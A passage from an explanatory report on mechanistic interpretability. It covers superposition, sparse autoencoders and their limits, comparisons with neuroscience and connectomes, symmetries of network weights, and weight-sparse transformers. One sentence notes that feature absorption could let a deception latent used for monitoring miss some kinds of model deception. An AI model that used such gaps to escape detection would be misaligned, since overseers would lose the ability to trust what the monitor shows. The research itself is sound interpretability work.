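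It fails badly when two features that are not neighbours are active together. With the same numbers, both their readings fall below zero, so ReLU sets them to zero, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.45. If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, this is rarely a problem, because 80% of the examples with any active feature have exactly one. If each is active half the time, only 16% do.

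Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were, because every overlap then added to the error. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the remaining interference as distortion that comes with extra capacity. Elhage and colleagues also showed that a small network can compute with features in superposition, for example by taking their absolute values. They suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones, but say it is very unclear which of their findings generalise beyond toy models.

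### Room for millions of directions

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.016 for n = 4,096, the width of a typical model with 8 billion weights. A standard probability argument shows that about exp(nε²/4) directions fit if the cosine between every pair must stay between −ε and ε.

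| Largest overlap allowed (ε) | Directions in 4,096 dimensions | Directions in 8,192 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| 0.1 | at least 28,000 | at least 780 million |
| 0.2 | at least 6 × 10¹⁷ | at least 4 × 10³⁵ |

For any fixed overlap above zero, the number grows exponentially with n, so doubling the width squares it. The tighter limit is on how many features can be active at once. Suppose 50 features are active on a token, each with length 1 and a random direction, in 4,096 dimensions. Each adds an amount with variance 1/4,096 to the reading of any other feature, so the total interference has a standard deviation of

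√(50 / 4,096) ≈ 0.11

An active feature reads about 1 and an inactive one about 0, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them well, and only about three inactive features in a million would exceed it by chance. With 500 active features, the standard deviation of the inactive features' readings is 0.35, and about 76,000 inactive features in a million would exceed the threshold.

Trained networks can do better than random directions. In the toy models, features that often occurred together tended to be at right angles, where they do not interfere, and features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions.

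### The neuron stops being the unit of study

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who sees this neuron fire cannot tell which of the four caused it, and silencing it disturbs all four. Its connections are also hard to interpret, because if two neurons each take part in ten features, the weight between them may reflect a hundred pairs of features.

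*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) measured this mixing with a small transformer trained on children's stories. Each feed-forward layer had 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active could fire on each token. A language model wrote descriptions of these neurons, which predicted with 87% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a new passage. Accuracy was 61% for an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well, and guessing gives 50%. In a second experiment, an ordinary dense layer was trained to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons.

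Neurons can respond to unrelated things even in a sparse network, as Bricken and colleagues found when they tried to build models without superposition. They explain this with an example in which a model has a single neuron, either on or off, and four equally common situations are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in situation A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to both situations, even though nothing is in superposition.

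The residual stream has no neurons. A feed-forward layer applies its activation function to each number separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such function, so one could rotate all its directions, adjust the weights to match, and get an equivalent model. Its individual numbers therefore have no special meaning, and researchers can record every activation exactly and still not know which directions to look at.

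### How a sparse autoencoder infers the features

An SAE tries to find those directions from the activations alone. As the previous section described, its decoder adds up the latents' directions to reconstruct the activation vector x, and its training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active latents. If the directions have length 1, the penalty is λ times the sum of the latents' activations. The remaining part, the encoder, computes how active each latent is:

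f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

This works much like the reading step in the toy model: it takes dot products, then applies a threshold that removes small amounts of interference. Stronger algorithms exist for finding a few directions that add up to a given vector. Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE partly because a stronger algorithm might find features that the network cannot use, since the network's own layers read features in a similarly simple way.

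The loss measures only how accurate and sparse the description is, not whether people can understand a latent or whether the model uses it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and concluded that researchers need different evidence for each of four claims: that an SAE has recovered the right features, that a label describes a latent correctly, that the model uses the latent, and that the latent is useful for some task.

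Even a successful edit does not prove that the model uses the edited direction on its own. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by editing one direction. Part of that direction correlated with the concept but had no effect on the output, while the rest affected the output but was normally dormant. The edit carried information from the first part to the second, along a route the model did not normally use.

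### Latents that split, merge and absorb one another

Researchers choose the number of latents, and their choice changes what the latents mean. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same one-layer model. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to base64 that decodes to ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more for base64. This is called feature splitting, and it can be helpful, since nobody had expected the model to distinguish base64 that decodes to text.

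Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a larger dictionary can add new information as well as split old latents. They copied latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents, all for the same layer of GPT-2 small. Some of the copied latents reduced the reconstruction error, so they contained information that the smaller SAE lacked. Others increased the error because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had.

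Latents can also merge. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, two of which activate for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so only one activates for a blue square. Training favours the larger dictionary because it is sparser, although the model may have only six features. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

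Feature absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a latent in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It fired on most of them but not on "short", which the model could spell correctly. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with "starts with S", but it fired strongly enough to supply about as much of that feature as the main latent usually did. When the researchers removed the aligned part of its direction, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

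The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let "starts with S" and "short" be two vectors of length 1 at right angles. If each has its own latent, the word "short" activates both at strength 1, and the penalty is 2λ. If a single latent points in their combined direction, it reconstructs the word equally well at strength √2, and the penalty is only about 1.41λ. The SAE therefore gets a lower loss if the "starts with S" latent stays off whenever the "short" latent activates.

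Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. This matters for monitoring because a latent for deception might fire on every example a researcher checks but not on some common kind of deception that has its own latent.

### Features spread over several layers

If a feature is spread over several layers, an SAE for one layer's output captures only part of it. An SAE for the residual stream after those layers can capture the whole feature, but it does not show which layers produced it. If each layer has its own SAE, a feature that persists through the model gets a new latent at each layer, and researchers have to work out which latents belong together. Cross-layer transcoders avoid this problem, but they take a lot of compute to train.

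With ordinary SAEs, researchers link the layers by estimating how a change to one latent affects the latents at the next layer. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested this on public TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. These SAEs keep only the 16 or 32 most active latents on each token. Removing one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases, because many inactive ones were just below the cut-off.

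The usual estimate assumes that the same latents stay active. On one pair of SAEs, its median error was 74% of the size of the true change. Li's correction, which recalculates which latents pass the cut-off, reduced this to 12%. However, when Li inserted the corrected latents into the model, they predicted its choice between singular and plural verbs less accurately than the uncorrected ones. The latents that had switched on or off added up to a larger change than the model's own. Some of what a TopK SAE appears to show about a model therefore comes from the SAE's cut-off.

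### Do two SAEs find the same features?

If an SAE recovered the model's real features, training it again should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

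Training more SAEs helped only slowly. With nine trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each still appeared in none of the others. Some of these latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

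Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and only 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Both found that longer training increases the overlap, but even after 10 billion tokens about 8% of the GPT-2 latents almost never recurred.

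Removing the unstable latents also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents, to compensate for their firing less often. Unstable latents more often responded to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles.

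Together, the unstable latents also covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE. A plane has no natural pair of axes, so one SAE may describe it with north and east and another with northeast and northwest. To test whether this could explain the instability, the researchers made artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but individual latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Much of the difference between SAEs may therefore be in how they divide a shared region. If so, the instability is less of a problem for finding out what information a model holds than for making a fixed list of its parts.

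How much two SAEs agree also depends on their design. In the JumpReLU design, shown in the table, each latent has its own learned threshold.

| Type of SAE on GPT-2 | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Latents that almost always recur | Latents that almost never recur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
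| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU version is the most stable but reconstructs the activations least accurately. Stability also doesn't prove that the features are correct. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the starting weights, so many SAEs can make the same mistake.

### Known features and random baselines

Researchers can check whether an SAE finds the right features by testing it on artificial data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most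 common. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

The sparse transformer trained on children's stories offers a more realistic test, because its neurons are known and clean. An SAE with the right number of latents, trained on a layer's output, found directions whose average cosine with the true directions was 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. The scale of the activations can also matter. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) tested this on artificial data in which some directions had been stretched up to 100 times more than others. Undoing the stretching before training the SAE raised the recovery score from 0.506 to 0.913, although the data contained the same information either way.

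The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. In the partly random version that came closest to the trained SAEs, each latent's direction started at random and had to stay within a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted SAEs explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on whether text descriptions of latents predicted when they fired, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing one fact without changing others.

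However, these directions were only partly random, which left the restricted SAEs plenty of room to learn. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, almost every real feature is nearly at right angles to a random starting direction. The best-placed of the 73,728 latents could therefore reach a cosine of about 0.68 with a given feature, close to the 0.7 that the studies of random seeds counted as a match.

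When the directions could not move at all, the SAEs did clearly worse on some tests, with explained variance falling to 58% and the editing score to about 0.6. But they could still match the trained SAEs at detecting a concept with a single latent. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so passing this test is weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on SAEs.

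Checking whether latents recur across SAEs trained from different random starts is a more discriminating test than scoring their descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The latents could still get high description scores, but few recurred from one SAE to the next.

### Circuits with few neurons

Some neurons have clear meanings despite superposition, such as the universal neurons in GPT-2 that respond to commas or medical text. In 2026, Aryaman Arora and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of feed-forward neurons can be about as small as circuits made of SAE latents. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb. The researchers also found small groups of neurons for single steps in a chain of reasoning,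 such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those groups. Using neurons directly avoids the compute needed to train an SAE and the doubts about its latents.

This is compatible with superposition, because a small circuit can consist of neurons with many functions. If a neuron responds to plural nouns, Korean text and web requests, a researcher who tests it only on English sentences about plural nouns will see what looks like a clean plural detector. The circuit describes the model well on those sentences, but it doesn't show what else the same neurons do, or how editing them would affect the model's handling of Korean text. For a narrow question, it may be best to start with the neurons. Someone looking for unknown features across all kinds of text still has to separate the concepts mixed together in each neuron.

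### Mixed neurons in brains

Neuroscientists encountered neurons with mixed responses before interpretability researchers did. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex show mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations of things, such as which object an animal has seen and what it now has to do. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two objects and then either recognise or reproduce it. The researchers could tell from the activity of the whole population which task a monkey was doing, even after they had removed each neuron's overall preference for one task. When the monkeys made mistakes, the activity was less varied, which the researchers traced to weaker mixed responses.

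Mixed neurons look much the same in a brain and in a language model, but they may exist for different reasons. Suppose a neuron should fire for object A in the recognition task and object B in the recall task, but not for the other two combinations. A neuron that simply adds up its inputs can do this only if some of those inputs respond to particular combinations of object and task, rather than to just one or the other. The prefrontal cortex may therefore use many neurons to represent a few variables in a form that is easy to read, whereas superposition fits many features into a few neurons. Both could occur in the same brain area.

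The idea behind SAEs comes partly from neuroscience. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a sparse dictionary on photographs of natural scenes, and its entries resembled the edge-detecting neurons of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. In their account, each entry corresponds to its own neuron. V1 has room for this because it has far more neurons than the roughly one million fibres in each optic nerve. A language model has much less room. A dictionary of a million latents for Kimi K2 has about 140 latents for every dimension of the residual stream.

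Neuroscientists also use sparse dictionaries to separate mixed signals. Bahareh Tolooshams, Demba Ba and colleagues developed DUNL (deconvolutional unrolled neural learning), which describes a recording as a sum of a few short response shapes, each with its own time and strength. Like an SAE, it has an encoder that finds a sparse description and a decoder that rebuilds the data from it. Dopamine neurons' response to a reward mixes a reaction to something happening with a signal of how much better or worse the reward was than expected. DUNL separated the two in individual trials.

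Both brains and language models therefore have neurons with mixed responses, whose components researchers have to infer. The number of components seems to differ greatly. Researchers used DUNL to separate two signals in the dopamine neurons, while they use SAEs to look for millions of features in language models. This comparison is rough because nobody knows how many features an area of the cortex represents.

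The things that activate a mixed neuron in an animal can also be more clearly related. The worm's ASH neurons respond to touch on the nose, very salty surroundings and harmful chemicals, all of which are reasons to back away. Korean text and academic citations have no such common purpose. Biologists can also tell where a mixed neuron is and what type of cell it is, which often narrows down its possible functions.

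## Networks without anatomy, cell types or a genome

A biologist can often guess what an unfamiliar neuron does from its location, its shape and the genes it expresses. A neuron in a transformer has a layer and an arbitrary number, so researchers have to work out its function from its activations and weights, and they have few categories for classifying what they find.

### Why related functions sit together in a brain

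An animal has to build and maintain every axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, and longer axons take more material and energy. According to *The Wiring Economy Principle*, building and running a brain takes a large share of the body's energy. Neurons that exchange many signals therefore tend to evolve close together. The worm *C. elegans* is an extreme case. Its 11 clusters of neurons could be arranged in 11!, or about 40 million, orders, and *Network architectures supporting learnability* reports that the worm's actual order needs the least wire.

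Péntek and Ercsey-Ravasz (2025), in *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, measured the main cable of about 103,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. The share of neurons with a cable of length d falls roughly as exp(−λd), with λ about 20 per millimetre, so the share halves with every extra 0.035 mm. They also grouped brain regions by how strongly the regions connect, and each group occupied its own part of the brain.

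Factors other than short wiring also affect the brain's layout. *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* tested the brains of 280 people and found that rearranging the regions on a computer could shorten the total wiring in every one. Brains may have some long connections because these reduce the number of steps between distant regions. A neuron's position is therefore good but not conclusive evidence about its function.

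### Cell types in the fruit fly

The adult fruit fly has the largest brain that biologists have mapped completely. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses across 78 regions of one female's brain. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) sorts those neurons into a hierarchy.

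| Level | Number | What defines it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flow | 3 | Whether the neuron brings signals in, sends them out or stays within the brain |
| Superclass | 9 | Broad role, such as sensory or motor |
| Hemilineage | 183 (central brain only) | Which half of a stem cell's offspring the neuron belongs to |
| Cell type | 8,453 | Shape and connections |
| Neuron | 139,255 | |

A map of one animal might describe only that animal, so Schlegel and colleagues compared theirs with the hemibrain, an earlier map of about half of another fly's brain. Its makers had proposed 5,235 cell types based on shape. Schlegel and colleagues found 56% of these easily and another 13% after merging or splitting some types, but they could not reliably find the remaining 32%. Nearly every hemibrain neuron had a lookalike in the new brain, so the problem was that the earlier team had drawn boundaries between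 similar cells that did not hold in a second animal. Schlegel and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter definition, in which a cell type is a group of cells that each resemble cells in another brain more than they resemble any other cell in their own.

Later work has largely confirmed the catalogue. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with 166,691 neurons and 11,691 types. They matched 97.5% of the neurons to a type in an earlier map, and revised the types of only about 4% of the neurons in the female brain. By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1–5% of a language model's neurons recur across training runs. The gap is very large, even though the tests are not equivalent. The biologists matched neurons to types by shape and wiring, while Gurnee and colleagues matched single neurons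 by their activity.

Fly brains differ from one another. If a connection between two types of neuron had more than ten synapses in one hemisphere, it appeared in the others over 90% of the time, but a connection with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42% chance of appearing in a given hemisphere of the new brain. The mushroom body, where flies store memories of smells, had about 30% more of its main type of neuron in the new brain than in the hemibrain.

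### What the types made it possible to predict

A connectome does not show how strong a synapse is or how quickly a neuron responds. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used cell types to help estimate both. They simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type have the same electrical properties, that synapses between the same two types have the same strength, and that the wiring repeats across the eye. These assumptions left 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million, and they set those numbers by training the simulation to detect motion in videos.

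The researchers had used no recordings of neurons, so they could check the result against 26 earlier studies that had. Together, their ten best simulations correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. Grouping neurons into types reduced the number of unknowns, but the predictions were poor when the simulation contained only the connections between types and not those between individual neurons.

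Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,000 neurons with a single adjustable number, the strength of one synapse. They used the simulation to predict which of 106 cell types would make a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, then tested each type by activating it with light in living flies. The simulation predicted 11 types, and ten of them worked, as did four of the other 95. Its predictions were correct for about 95% of the types, but predicting that none would work would have been correct for 87%. Still, it identified ten of the 14 types that worked, and the wiring was essential. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, simulated sugar made the relevant motor neuron fire in only one of 100 runs, compared with every run using the real wiring.

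Cell types also let biologists guess what unrecorded neurons do. Biologists have measured the visual responses of fewer than 20% of the more than 200 types that lie entirely within the fly's optic lobe. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) argued from wiring alone that six types help the fly see shapes, because each collects signals from a row of neighbouring points in the eye and so should respond to edges at one angle. Interpretability researchers can record every neuron in a neural network, but they have no catalogue of types.

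### Reordering a layer changes nothing

The output of a hidden layer is a sum over its neurons:

y = Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Here wⱼ contains the incoming weights of neuron j, bⱼ is a constant, σ is the activation function and aⱼ contains the outgoing weights. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that the order of the neurons is arbitrary because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A layer with m neurons has m! possible orders, or about 10^13,000 for m = 4,096.

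Any reordering of the worm's eleven clusters would use more wire, but reordering the neurons in a network's layer needs no extra connections, because each neuron can take input from every number in the residual stream whatever its position. The size of a neuron's weights can also be arbitrary. If the activation function is ReLU, doubling the neuron's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights gives the same result.

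Training does not favour any of these orders either. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that if a layer's initial weights are independent draws from one distribution, training is equally likely to produce the final network with that layer's neurons in any order. Which neuron gets which number therefore depends on the random starting weights. The same applies to attention heads, which can also be reordered. "Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small" is a useful name because everyone has the same file, but the 7 doesn't indicate what the head does.

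Researchers can partly undo the shuffling. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) describes a method called Git Re-Basin, which reorders the neurons of one network so that its weights line up as closely as possible with those of another. The method matches one layer at a time and repeats this until nothing changes. It would provide a standard anatomy if two training runs differed only in the order of their neurons. But Gurnee and colleagues searched for matching neurons regardless of order and found few, so the networks also differ in what their neurons do.

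### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream has even more freedom, because engineers can rotate it if they adjust the weights to match. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that every part that reads from the stream first undoes the rotation, and every part that writes to it applies the rotation to its result. The stream also passes through a normalisation step called RMSNorm, which still works because it divides each vector by its length, and rotation does not change that length. *ARO* (2026) adds that the rotation has to be the same in every layer, in the table of token vectors and in the final step that produces the prediction.

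A model with a width of 4,096 can be rotated through about 8.4 million independent angles (4,096 × 4,095 / 2). Each combination of angles changes the weights but not the model's behaviour.

In practice, some design details do single out particular axes. LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation, subtracts the average of the vector's numbers before rescaling it. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), this singles out the direction in which all the numbers are equal, so one can rotate such a model freely only after moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each number by its own learned factor, or gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if these gains stay in place and differ from one another, the only changes of axes still allowed are reordering them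 and flipping their signs.

Some dimensions of the residual stream carry unusually large values, which would be unlikely if all directions were equivalent. In 2023, Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Chris Olah provisionally attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions. The large values make it hard to store activations with few bits, so the QuaRot method rotates models to spread them out.

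However, these favoured axes do not amount to an anatomy, because dimension 1,000 of the residual stream is no more closely related to dimension 1,001 than to any other.

### Layers and heads as a coarse anatomy

Layers, unlike neurons, have a fixed order, and a component's layer gives some indication of its role. Early layers mostly handle the surface of the text, middle layers represent more of its meaning, and late layers prepare the prediction. Korznikov and colleagues found a simple example in their sparse transformer trained on children's stories. The model predicted "eat" as the next word in a sentence about a hungry boy named Jack who went looking for something to eat, and 11 neurons were enough to reproduce this prediction. Neurons in the first layer responded to particular words, neurons in the first two layers responded to hunger and names, and neurons in the last three promoted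 verbs and the word "eat".

Attention heads are the closest thing neural networks have to cell types, since induction heads and successor heads recur in many models. But researchers recognise an induction head by its behaviour, whereas a biologist can recognise a cell type by its shape before knowing its function.

The division of a neural network into layers and experts is a very coarse anatomy. A cell type in the fly has about 16 neurons on average, while the experts in one layer of Kimi K3 have about 2.7 million in total. Each expert has only about 3,000, so it could conveniently be studied like an organ if it had a clear function. However, Korznikov and colleagues cite research from 2026 that found that the units of mixture-of-experts models still respond to unrelated things.

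### Are brains easier to read because they are modular?

In an online discussion, a commenter who had studied the brain for years accepted that single biological neurons are harder to study than artificial ones, but argued that the brain is easier to understand as a system. One reason was that the brain is modular. For example, the substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain, has a specific job that is much the same in different people and even different species, and it is found in the same place. The other reason was that brains are hard to rewire. The commenter thought that someone with electrodes in their brain could learn to feel less fear, but could not feel the same fear and hide it in another part of the brain. Another participant pointed out that a function in a deep network can be anywhere, or in several places at once, and may be somewhere else after retraining.

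A critic replied that the substantia nigra is hundreds of millions of years old and that most animals with one have not been very intelligent. The animals people consider intelligent have more general-purpose tissue, such as the cerebral cortex. If flexible intelligence depends on such tissue, there may be a limit to how modular a capable system can be.

The commenter answered that the cortex is much less flexible than people imagine. Its long-range connections form before birth, and afterwards a neuron can move its endings only slightly. People who recover from a stroke do so largely because neurons at the edge of the damage take over. Someone else objected that artificial networks also have fixed connections, yet can learn very different functions just by changing the strengths of those connections.

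That objection is right about learning, but knowing a neuron's location rules out most of its possible functions in a fly and very few in a transformer. The fly's connectome has about 15 million connections between pairs of neurons, so a neuron sends signals to about 108 others on average, or 0.08% of the brain. A transformer neuron can read from and write to the entire residual stream.

*The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, an online essay, offers some historical evidence that brains are easier to read than artificial neural networks. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would seek out electrical stimulation of certain brain regions. The researchers had crude electrodes and no way to copy or pause a rat, yet the method has worked in every vertebrate tested. The essay suggests that sparse connections, the energy cost of widespread activity and the specialisation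 of regions may all have helped. It also concedes that neuroscientists have put in more work, and that successes with brains may get more publicity.

Researchers can now influence language models as directly as Olds and Milner influenced rats with electrodes. Goodfire, for example, made R1 divide instead of multiply. The remaining difference is that Olds and Milner's successors could put their electrodes in the same region of the next rat's brain, while the refusal latent that He, Wang and colleagues found in one Qwen3 model did not help them locate the corresponding latent in a larger Qwen3 model.

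### The genome and the training code

Cell types recur because a genome is too short to specify each connection. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) puts the information in human DNA at 6 billion bits at most, while the human brain is commonly estimated to have 100 trillion synapses. The genome can therefore contain only general rules for building a brain, such as which kinds of cell to make and where to grow them.

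Most neurons in a fly's central brain come from about 120 stem cells on each side, each with its own pattern of active genes. Every stem cell produces its neurons in a set order, so exactly that the two sides of the central brain differ by only 27 neurons out of more than 32,000. Biologists can also use the genes to control particular cell types. Shiu and colleagues could test their predictions because they had flies in which only a chosen type of neuron responded to light.

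Nobody knows a small set of rules that would generate a trained model's weights. At 8 bits per weight, Kimi K2's weights take up about 8.3 trillion bits, nearly 1,400 times the most information the human genome could hold.

Lillicrap and Kording reply that the code that trains a neural network is a short description of it. A program of fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and researchers understand such code much better than the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this difference to the amount of detail a network has to absorb from the world. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without ever losing, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found such a short list for Go, or for recognising a balloon. Lillicrap and Kording expect the same to be true of brains, and advise neuroscientists to study how brains develop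 and learn instead of trying to describe the result. They allow that strong modularity might make real brains easier to understand than artificial networks.

This is a good argument about where understanding comes from, but training code does not help a researcher in the way a genome helps a biologist. A genome makes cells differ from one another in the same way in every animal, so a name such as "Tm1" refers to the same kind of cell in every fly. Training code treats all the neurons in a layer alike, and only random numbers make them differ. The code is also only part of the instructions for making a model, which include the training text. Kimi K2's training text contained about 15 tokens for every weight, so its full instructions are longer than the model itself.

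The genome is least useful for explaining what an animal learns. The successful predictions in the fly were about feeding and motion detection, which depend heavily on inherited wiring. In the mushroom body, where the fly learns about smells, each neuron's inputs are largely random. A language model's knowledge is mostly learned, so even the equivalent of a biologist's full set of cell types might not explain much of it.

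### Training networks to have structure

Some researchers have tried to give networks the kind of structure that brains get from physical constraints. In 2023, Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark gave each neuron in a small network a position in space and added a wiring cost to the training loss. In simplified form, the loss was

L = task error + λ Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between neurons i and j. Ordinary training cannot move a neuron, so their program also swapped neurons within a layer whenever this shortened the wiring. On simple tasks, such as computing several independent formulas, the networks separated into visible modules.

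Neil Rathi, Johannes Mehrer and colleagues applied a related idea to language in 2024. Their model, TopoLM, is a transformer about the size of GPT-2 small, with the units of each layer arranged on a square grid. They trained it to predict text while keeping the activity of neighbouring units similar. Units that responded to verbs and units that responded to nouns formed separate clusters, much like those seen in scans of the human brain. But the part of the training loss that encourages this similarity takes only the distances between units into account, so a mirror image of the grid would do equally well. A second model could have its verb cluster on the opposite side, whereas the visual cortex is at the back of the brain in everyone.

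Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the number of connections instead of their length. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can use only a few positions in the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many positions.

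The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the network frozen at its average activations. The circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the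 network, including the nine the circuit uses, so a researcher might have found the circuit without knowing the task.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close nested lists with too few brackets. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence that they understood the mechanism, and that ordinary models may share it. But this circuit was more entangled with the rest of the network, and the team thought it would be hard to trace without examples of the task. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took about a day's work.

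These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. If the same ratio applied to Kimi K2, whose main training run would cost about $6 million on the earlier estimate, a sparse equivalent would cost between $600 million and $6 billion to train. The team also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. They conclude that the method cannot fully explain a frontier model or produce an interpretable one.

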